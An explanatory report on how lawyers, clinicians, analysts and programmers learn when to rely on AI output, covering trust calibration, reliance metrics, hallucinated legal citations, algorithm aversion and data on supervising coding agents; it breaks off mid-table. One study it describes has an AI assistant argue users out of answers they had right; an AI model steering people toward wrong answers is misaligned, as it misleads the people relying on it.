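# How Lawyers, Clinicians and Analysts Learn When to Rely on AI

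## What it means to rely on AI well

Many professionals now review the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems as part of their work. For example, software may flag a possible lung cancer on a chest X-ray. Because the flag may be wrong, the radiologist has to decide each time whether to act on it, check it against earlier X-rays or disregard it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a change of role from decision-maker to AI reviewer, in which clinicians accept, reject or revise the output and become the "final filter". This arrangement assumes that people review effectively and consistently, but the agency says they do not always do so.

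Research on how people work with machines distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how dependable a tool is, while reliance is accepting, using or acting on its output. A radiologist who distrusts the software may still order a follow-up scan when it flags a possible tumour, because missing a tumour is far worse than ordering a needless scan. A colleague who trusts the same software may dismiss the flag because she recognises an old scar.

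*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of machines, argues that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Beliefs about a tool shape trust, which is an attitude. That attitude shapes an intention to rely on the tool, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts a machine may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

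People can also rely heavily on AI that they don't trust much. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used interviews and think-aloud sessions to study how students choose between human experts and AI systems. The students faulted the AI for invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily, partly because asking a human expert had social drawbacks that asking software did not.

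### Why language models are hard to learn

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, so it can respond in good prose to almost any request. Older automation had narrower jobs. An autopilot holds a course and a smoke alarm sounds or stays silent, so someone who has used one for a while has seen most of what it does.

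Fluent prose makes it harder to learn when to rely on a language model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models present fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, so users can mistake polish for reliability. The models' wide range of uses also creates an "illusion of universal competence". A user who has seen a model draft a good letter has learned little about whether it can give the correct date of a statute.

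AI's skill is also uneven in ways that are hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as highly competent at some tasks and error-prone at others, and users do not at first know which are which. A model may answer one question correctly, then give a plausible but wrong answer to a similar one. A small change in phrasing or formatting can be enough to cause the error. Even a correct figure for average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

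The best-known failure is hallucination, in which a language model presents false content as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to how developers train and grade the models. Most tests give credit for a right answer and none for admitting uncertainty, so a model scores better by guessing than by abstaining, as a student does on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

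*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If a tool's errors follow no detectable pattern, judging case by case doesn't help, and the best policy is to follow the tool always if it does better on average than the person, and never if it does worse. Case-by-case judgment can help only when errors are systematic. Language models do have systematic weaknesses, but users have to find them by learning which tasks go wrong, because the wording of an answer shows so little about whether it is correct. Better models make fewer errors, but their weaknesses are no easier to find. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be harder to spot, since the text around them will be more convincing.

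### Misuse, disuse and the fit of trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined terms for how people rely on automation and how they get it wrong, with aircraft and industrial control in mind. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. The best-known example of such bias is automation bias, the habit of following a recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped.

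False alarms are a common cause of disuse. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, and a detector catches every case but also goes off for 5% of healthy patients, then testing 1,000 patients will produce one true alarm and about 50 false ones. Staff who learn to ignore the detector are responding sensibly to what they see, but one day they will ignore the true alarm. People can also stop using a tool after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

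*Abuse*, the last of the four terms, occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. An example would be a firm that installs a drafting tool and asks its staff to check every draft, but sets aside no time for checking. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an individual's bad habits with a tool may stem from a management decision.

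Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See attribute such failures partly to a poor fit between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and they describe this fit in three ways.

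- **Calibration** is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust registers differences in capability. It is poor when a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in trust.
- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the machine (functional specificity), or to its capability at a particular moment or in a particular situation (temporal specificity).

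Suppose a lawyer uses a model equally often to summarise documents, where it is right 90% of the time, and to find precedents, where it is right 60% of the time. The lawyer expects it to be right about 75% of the time on either task. That trust is calibrated on average, but it is too low for summaries and too high for precedents. It lacks functional specificity, and raising or lowering its overall level will not fix that. If the vendor then updates the model and it gets better at finding precedents, a lawyer whose trust stays at 75% will also show low temporal specificity.

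Because language models are unevenly reliable, finding the right general level of trust is a small part of using them well. The larger part is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the model in the cases where it is right and not in those where it is wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state that to complement an AI system, a person must follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct, and experiments show that people often cannot do this.

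### Measuring reliance

The simplest way to score reliance is to sort every decision by whether the AI output was right and whether the person accepted it.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **Person rejects** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Two rates follow from the columns:

- Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
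- Underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Neither means much without the other. Someone who accepts everything has an underreliance rate of zero and an overreliance rate of 100%, and someone who rejects everything has the reverse. (Organisations that audit their reviewers look at related figures: the catch rate, or share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, or share of right outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse.)

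Judging decisions in hindsight, as the table does, can be unfair to the person. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and an error does little harm, accepting its output without a check may be sensible even when it turns out badly. Verification, meaning a check against a source independent of the model, takes time and effort. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), a study of how AI models handle unreliable partners, describes a trade-off that also applies to people: a reliable contribution may still deserve a check when errors are severe, while a check whose result could not change the decision is worth very little. Over many cases, though, the effect of hindsight evens out, and the two rates describe how well someone separates good output from bad.

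The table also counts some cases of agreement as reliance. If a radiologist has already concluded that an X-ray shows cancer and the software then flags it, the case falls in one of the "accepts" cells even though the radiologist didn't rely on the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) concludes that we cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore record the person's own judgement before showing the advice. The person decides, sees the AI's answer, and decides again. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They discard the four in which the first judgement and the advice agree, and build two measures from the rest:

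- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and someone who judged all advice correctly would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will do so in practice, because people have no basis for recognizing random errors.

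### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two contract reviewers, Adams and Brook, each check the same 1,000 contracts for a certain clause with help from a language model. For each contract, the reviewer writes down a yes-or-no answer, sees the model's answer, and then gives a final one. The model is right on 800 contracts. Each reviewer's first answers are also right on 800, and the reviewers' errors are unrelated to the model's. So each reviewer's first answer is right on 640 of the 800 contracts that the model gets right, and on 160 of the 200 that it gets wrong.

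Both reviewers keep their answer whenever the model agrees with it, which happens on 680 contracts (640 where the reviewer and the model are both right and 40 where both are wrong). On the other 320, they disagree with the model, and each reviewer switches to the model's answer in half of these cases. Adams switches in 144 of the 160 cases where the model is right and in only 16 of the 160 where it is wrong. Brook switches in 80 of each, which is no better than choosing at random.

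| | Adams | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the model's | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
| First answers changed after seeing the model's | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| Overreliance rate | 56 of 200 (28%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Underreliance rate | 16 of 800 (2%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 144 of 160 (90%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 144 of 160 (90%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
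| Correct final answers | 928 | 800 |

Adams and Brook accept the model's answers equally often and change their minds equally often, so a manager who tracks either rate can't tell them apart. Yet Adams gets 128 more contracts right than either the model or an unaided reviewer. Brook gets 800 right, the same score Brook would have reached by ignoring the model or by accepting all its answers without opening a contract.

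According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person improves on the AI alone when they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. Adams rejects 144 wrong recommendations and 16 right ones, which meets this condition. Brook rejects 80 of each, so Brook's review adds nothing.

The overreliance row also shows why the first judgement matters. Of the 56 wrong answers that Adams accepted, 40 were on contracts that Adams had already misread alone, so the total overstates how often the model misled this calibrated reviewer. Adams switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one on only 16 contracts, compared with 80 for Brook.

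*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same separation formally. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats the difficulty of telling good signals from bad as a separate source of loss. By that definition, Adams and Brook rely on the model equally and differ only in how well they tell good signals from bad. The usual remedies for bad reliance are to urge staff to use the tool more or to be more sceptical of it. These target how often Brook follows the model, when Brook needs to get better at judging which recommendations to follow.

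In real experiments too, a higher rate of appropriate reliance does not necessarily mean better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the advice more, and the increase was not detectably different for right and wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than not, getting people to follow all of its advice more often will raise this rate.

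### What trust questionnaires measure

Because behaviour can mislead, another option is to ask people directly, and trust questionnaires do provide some information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's scores on a scale of trust and intention to rely correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such questionnaires, reports that scores on a three-item trust scale changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy a system was, and predicted people's intention to rely.

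How much people rely on a tool is different from whether they rely on it at the right moments, as an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows. They asked 200 people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of an AI classifier. Half saw only the classifier's verdict, and the others also saw the words that had influenced it most. The people who saw this explanation were somewhat better at taking good advice. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9%, compared with 29.6% for the other group, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (69.5% with the explanation and 71.9% without it). The improvement did not show up in the trust ratings, which averaged 4.45 in one group and 4.40 in the other on a seven-point scale.

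Across individuals, trust did predict behaviour in that experiment, though the effects were small. People who trusted the classifier more switched to its correct advice more often, but they also resisted its wrong advice less often. Adams and Brook could easily get the same score on a trust questionnaire.

Trust scores can even mislead, because people who score as more trusting sometimes catch more of a machine's failures. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, and call for more research on this.

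People can also change their opinion of an AI assistant without changing how much they rely on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for a wrong one. On the fifth, in one experiment, it always argued against an answer that the participant had got right with high confidence. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, 48% gave in to the assistant that had been wrong on the first four and 38% to the one that had been right, a difference that chance could explain. But the assistant's record did affect how deceptive they rated it afterwards.

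The better measures are harder to use. Someone has to know which AI outputs were right, and the person using the AI has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues concede that this second requirement changes the task, since people who have worked through a case alone may be less open to advice. In a clinic, the clinician would have to read the X-ray before seeing the AI's flag. The evidence also comes mostly from people with little at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

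The accept/reject scheme suits a yes-or-no question about a clause, but it is harder to apply to language models because much professional work with them consists of long exchanges that end in a document. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may rely on some parts of an output and reject others, and that a model's influence spreads over many turns of conversation. A lawyer may keep the structure of a memo the model drafted, rewrite its argument and leave in one citation to a case that does not exist. The court will still find that citation, even though the lawyer rejected most of the draft by word count.

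## How trust grows with use

People learn how reliable a tool is from the errors they notice, and these can be a small part of the errors the tool makes. A lawyer who files a model's draft without checking it won't learn that it cites an invented case unless a judge or an opponent later finds the error.

### What a user can learn from experience

A simple way to model this learning is to suppose that the user keeps a running estimate:

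- Estimated error rate = errors noticed ÷ outputs used

A user's estimate of the AI's error rate falls a little with each output that seems fine and rises with each error the user notices. If the user checks every output accurately, the estimate settles near the true rate. The estimate is too low when the user checks only some outputs and counts the rest as correct.

Suppose a tool gets 10% of its outputs wrong. A careful new user checks the first 20 and finds 2 errors. Checking takes time and the tool looks fairly good, so the user checks only 10 of the next 100, finds 1 error, and assumes the other 90 are right.

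| | Outputs | Checked | Actual errors | Errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Second stretch | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 30 | 12 | 3 |

The user checked 30 of the 120 outputs and found 3 errors. Dividing by all 120, the user estimates an error rate of 2.5%, a quarter of the true rate, and has missed nine errors. Dividing by the 30 checked outputs would have given the correct rate of 10%.

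The estimate keeps falling if the user goes on checking one output in ten. After another 1,000 outputs it will be about 13 in 1,120, or 1.2%. In the long run it approaches the product of three numbers:

- true error rate × share of outputs checked × share of errors that a check finds

Here that is 10% × 10% × 100%, or 1%. If a user responds to a lower estimate by checking even less, the estimate will fall further, although the tool is no better than before. Checks also rarely catch 100% of errors. If a quick read finds only half of them, the estimate halves, and counting only the checked outputs won't correct for the missed errors.

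Many users check the outputs that look odd, which leads to a different mistake. Suppose 10 outputs in 100 are wrong, and 4 of those 10 look odd. The user checks the 10 oddest-looking outputs, finds the 4 errors, and concludes that this model's errors are easy to spot. But the 90 unchecked outputs contain 6 more errors, which the user missed because they looked normal.

Even someone who checks every output needs to see many of them to learn much about how reliable a tool is. A tool with a 1% error rate shows no error in 100 uses about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), and a tool with a 3% error rate does so about 5% of the time. A user has to check about 300 outputs from the 1% tool to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. Early luck also affects trust, since about 12% of people using the tool in the example would find no error in their first 20 checks and would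 have little reason to keep checking.

These calculations also work only if the user can find out which outputs were wrong. An analyst who never learns how forecasts turned out cannot count the errors.

### Does trust rise with use?

Several studies have found that trust in AI grows with use, sometimes within a single conversation. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with the help of a language model and rated their trust in it as they went. Their average trust rose by 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability fell by 0.115.

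*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, even though they recognised its imperfections. The system's consistency and transparency seemed to matter as well as its performance. Use of an AI tool also grew over time at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya.

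Programming students are a counterexample. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students more often reported increased trust just after first using an AI assistant, and decreased trust after extended use. This may be because faulty code often fails when run, so programmers notice errors that a reader of fluent prose would miss.

Noticing an error doesn't always lower trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering false output hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. The updating model can partly explain this, because some participants already knew about hallucinations, and an error that users expect gives them no new information. But participants also adjusted their trust to the stakes of the task, which a single estimated error rate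 doesn't account for.

### Law students and "verification drift"

*Borderline disaster* (2025), a study by Armin Alimardani of the University of Wollongong in Australia, suggests that teaching people why they should check AI's output is not enough to keep them checking. Law students had to write a submission to government about self-driving vehicles, and could use AI if they backed its claims with credible sources. Alimardani first explained why models produce false information and then, according to the University of Wollongong, ran five hands-on practice sessions with feedback. Of the 72 students on the course, 28 agreed to let Alimardani study their assignments.

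Several of them still submitted false material. Some cited academic sources that do not exist, according to the University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*. In LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, Alimardani writes that wholly invented sources were rare. More often, students cited a real source for something it did not say. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas, but the source's claim was about shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

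Such errors are hard to see. Alimardani missed several at first and found them only after spending hours on each assignment comparing claims with sources. So a student who reads a draft and decides it makes sense will count many wrong statements as correct.

Alimardani calls what may have happened verification drift. Users begin cautiously, knowing that the model can fabricate. As they read, its authoritative tone and the accurate passages around the errors make the text seem reliable, until checking no longer seems necessary. The result is the same as in the 120-output example, but here good prose makes users less careful without any run of successful checks.

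The study shows that trained students submitted false material, but it is weak evidence that they drifted into checking less. Alimardani offers drift as "one possible explanation". The study used finished assignments and the students' notes on how they had used AI, so it doesn't show how much anyone checked at the start and at the end. A student who never meant to check would submit the same false claim as one who began carefully and relaxed.

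The evidence for drift in practising lawyers is weaker still. Alimardani extends the idea to them because they keep filing invented cases despite years of publicity. In April 2026, for example, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs contained numerous references to nonexistent cases, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. But a sanction shows only that a lawyer failed to check, not that the lawyer once checked carefully and gradually stopped. The time that checking takes may explain the failure just as well. To establish drift, researchers would have to track how often the same lawyers check AI output over months of use.

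### How clinicians form a view of a model

In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (2026), Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues interviewed 12 US clinicians and watched them work through two difficult hospital cases with a language model. The study covered typed conversation, visual displays of the AI's reasoning, and voice, though the clinicians discussed voice without trying it.

In 86% of the encounters, clinicians used the model to look up facts such as a dose or a guideline. In 70% they scanned its answer for a keyword or number and skipped the rest. One clinician worked out an antibiotic plan aloud before asking the model about the dose, and described looking for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay".

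Clinicians can't easily learn how reliable a model is when they judge its answers against their own plans, because an answer that agrees with the plan seems right even when both are wrong. Clinicians who skip the model's reasoning also don't find out whether it reasons well. Some told the researchers that the model could probably analyse a case in depth, but that they had chosen not to ask it to.

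The clinicians also did not want the model's own estimates of uncertainty. One clinician who was shown a recommendation with a confidence of 63% said the number didn't correspond to any decision they make. Others wanted a plain yes or no. With accurate confidence figures, they could have seen which answers most needed checking.

Five of the clinicians became more critical when the researchers asked them to write a note to a specialist, as they would for a real consultation, and use it as their prompt. They checked whether the model had understood the main problem and found fault with the order of its advice. The study observed 12 people in single 90-minute sessions, so it shows how clinicians form impressions of a model but not how those impressions change over months of work.

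In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' impressions of language models with the models' scores on a standard test. For each of nine clinical cases, they collected six analyses from language models and three from doctors. They put the analyses into a uniform style and asked 37 other physicians to score and rank them. The physicians ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, two leading models of 2025, highest overall. Senior specialists came just behind, and doctors working outside their specialty came last.

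The researchers combined the physicians' scores into a measure of perceived capability and compared it with each model's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a test built from real cases. More accurate models generally seemed more capable, but the gain in perceived capability shrank among the most accurate models. Six models are too few to establish the shape of this relationship. If the pattern holds, physicians will notice improvements less in models that are already good.

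Clinical acceptability, meaning whether the advice seemed coherent and feasible and seemed to account for risk, influenced these physicians' rankings most. The logic of the questions put to the patient came second. Diagnostic accuracy came third, even though the physicians could see a reference diagnosis beside each analysis, which is more help than they would get in a clinic.

The physicians' impressions also depended on which cases they saw, because each model did better on some cases than on others. Agreement between physicians on the rankings ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 depending on the case, where 1 is complete agreement. Two doctors who each try the same model on a few patients could reasonably form different opinions of it.

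An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from a recording of the visit. Learning when to rely on it should be easier, because the clinician was in the room and can compare the note with what happened. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, clinicians said they had learned how far to rely on scribes through hands-on use, a sense of personal responsibility and informal help from colleagues. One clinician still reviewed every note and corrected its mistakes.

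### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Software companies can observe what users do as they gain experience, on a far larger scale than any of these studies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

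People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise in interruptions, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

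The figures show that experienced users rely on the agent more, but not whether they judge better when to rely on it. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the agent's errors users let through. Interruptions are a poor substitute because many have little to do with errors. In 17% of cases, for example, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

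Some of the added trust may be deserved, because the agent was improving. When Anthropic's staff used it, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Approving every step is not necessarily safer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is more direct evidence of fading vigilance than the law students' assignments, although it covers single sessions of software work. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and team plans.

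Knowledge of the subject may matter more than experience with the tool. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated how well users understood the task in about 400,000 sessions. An accountant who has never programmed, but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, would count as an expert. Experts delegated more, with each prompt setting off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' ended in verified success, compared with 4% of the novices'. This fits the updating model, in which a check is only as good as the checker's ability to recognise an error. However, the ratings of expertise and success are not fully independent, because Claude judged both from the same transcripts.

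Lawyers and doctors may not come to trust AI in the same way as programmers. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but checking a legal argument may take as much expertise as writing one. Anthropic warns that in such fields the move from approving an AI's actions to monitoring them may be slower or take a different form.

### Rising concern among UK lawyers

In law, surveys show worry about AI growing along with its use. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports on 543 UK legal professionals surveyed in mid-2026. Adoption of AI had reached 94%, and 74% used it at least weekly. The share concerned about inaccurate or fabricated output had risen from 57% in early 2024 to 83%. One in ten said they depended on AI to do their jobs.

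LexisNexis sells legal research services and AI tools that draw on them, so it benefits if lawyers distrust general-purpose chatbots. The same survey reports that 81% feel more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources. The figures also compare successive surveys, so some of the change may come from differences in who responded.

If the trend is real, it seems to conflict with the updating model, in which people grow more confident as they check less and less. Lawyers may be noticing more errors because they use AI more, or they may be reading about colleagues sanctioned by judges. The survey measured concern about AI in general, and someone can worry about fabricated cases and still not check the citations in today's draft. Alimardani's students had also heard a lot about the risk.

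### When the model changes

Past experience is a good guide only if the tool stays the same, but developers keep replacing their language models, sometimes under an unchanged product name. Suppose a user has checked 300 outputs and found 30 errors (10%). An update then cuts the true error rate to 2%. After 100 more checks and 2 more errors, the user's overall estimate is 32 in 400, or 8%. The user still thinks the tool makes errors four times as often as it does, and will waste time on checks or ignore good advice.

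An update can also make a model worse at something it used to do well. Suppose a user has seen 300 correct outputs on one kind of task, and an update raises the error rate on that task from near zero to 5%. The next 20 checks will turn up one error on average, so the user's running estimate of the error rate will be 1 in 320, or about 0.3%. Restarting the count after each update would solve this, but the user would have to go back to checking everything when long experience has made that seem unnecessary. Even if the average error rate stays the same, the errors may move to tasks on which the user has learned to trust the model.

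People can overestimate how much a model has improved if, as Ibrahim and colleagues expect, better models make errors that are harder to spot. Suppose an update halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but the user's checks now catch only 40% of errors, down from 80%. The user will find errors in 2% of outputs instead of 8%, so the error rate will seem to have fallen by three quarters when it has only halved.

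The Claude Code data suggest that users adjust gradually. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust was one of several causes. Anthropic also argues that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

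Reports that AI models are improving may not apply to the model a given professional uses. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that hallucination rates in legal contexts are probably not improving for free and low-cost models. A lawyer who has learned to rely on a firm's paid research tool can't assume that a free chatbot is as reliable.

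## What an error does to trust

If people just kept count of a tool's errors, one more mistake would matter little after a long record. A user who had found 10 errors in 100 outputs, and then another in the next output, would raise the estimated error rate from 10% to 10.9%. Some people react far more strongly and give up a tool that still does better than they do, while others notice an error and change nothing.

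### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence for the strong reaction comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They read a few facts about each past applicant, such as work experience and test scores, and forecast how well the applicant later did compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

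The researchers varied what people saw before choosing between their own forecasts and a model's. One group made 15 practice forecasts and, after each, saw their own forecast, the model's and the true result. Another group saw only how their own forecasts turned out, a third saw only how the model's did, and a fourth had no practice. Before a paid round of ten forecasts, each person had to decide whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

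The model was the better choice. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on this task, and 90–97% larger when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and the human make forecasts, and 610 of them (82%) saw the model do better. They were still among the least likely to choose the model, and most people who had seen its results bet on the human.

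Misjudging the model explains only part of this. In the larger of two airline studies, people who had no practice expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right; it placed 6. People who had watched it expected about 15. Seeing its errors made their expectations more realistic, and they still expected it to get more states right than they would themselves. Yet their reliance on it got worse. Among people who thought the model more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% bet on it after seeing its results, compared with 63% of those who had not seen them.

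Beliefs about learning may explain some of the rest. Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and at weighing information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect a model to repeat its error but expect to learn from their own.

### How general is the aversion?

Other researchers have often cited this work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half the labels attributed the advice to an algorithm and half to other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

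- Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people, so someone who first guessed 143 pounds would raise their guess by 9 pounds on the algorithm's advice and by 6 pounds on other people's. In another experiment, which reused the airline task, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own.

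The two sets of results are consistent because none of these people had seen the algorithm make a mistake. People seem to start willing to rely on an algorithm and become less willing once they see it err. Jones and colleagues report a similar pattern in conversations with language models, where reliance started high and fell only when people had evidence of errors. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant's accuracy made no reliable difference to how often they followed it.

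Professionals may start with less trust in advice than lay people do. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals the same forecasting questions as lay people. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both an algorithm and other people, which made their forecasts less accurate than those of lay people who received the algorithm's advice. That comparison rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

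The original experiments also forced an all-or-nothing choice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) relaxed this rule. They asked 288 people to forecast school students' maths results and told them a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to take its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and they moved the forecasts by less than 5 on average. In a later study, people who could adjust the forecasts also kept their confidence in the model after it erred.

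This result suggests that professionals should be less averse to a language model's drafts, which they can edit, than to forecasts they must take or leave. But a lawyer can rewrite a model's memo without limit, and that carries a risk, because people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them. Participants with limited freedom to adjust forecasts did better over time than those with unlimited freedom.

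### What decides the size of the fall

Early errors can do lasting damage to trust, at least among people able to recognise them. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 116 people the same 40 pictures of insects and their relatives, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the correct labels first and others all the wrong ones, and everyone rated their trust after every five pictures.

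People with training in entomology trusted the classifier less on average if they saw its errors first. Their trust stayed low when the correct labels arrived, whereas experts who began with correct labels adjusted their trust as the errors appeared. This difference in how they adjusted is better evidence than the lower average, which even someone keeping an exact count would show if the errors came first. Novices trusted the classifier in either order because they lacked the knowledge to spot its mistakes.

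A bad start could do more harm at work than in this experiment. Participants had to look at all 40 pictures, but a professional who gives up on a tool after a bad first day never sees the good outputs that would have corrected the impression.

How confident the tool sounded also matters. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, with an earlier generation of tools in mind. They simulated an AI that gave short answers to questions and displayed its confidence as a percentage. Participants bet up to 10 cents on whether each of 60 answers was right, and learned the result immediately. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

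In normal operation the AI was right 70% of the time, and it displayed higher confidence when it was right. One group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with a stated confidence of 70–100%, then 45 normal ones. They bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 for people who saw only normal answers. The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
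|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
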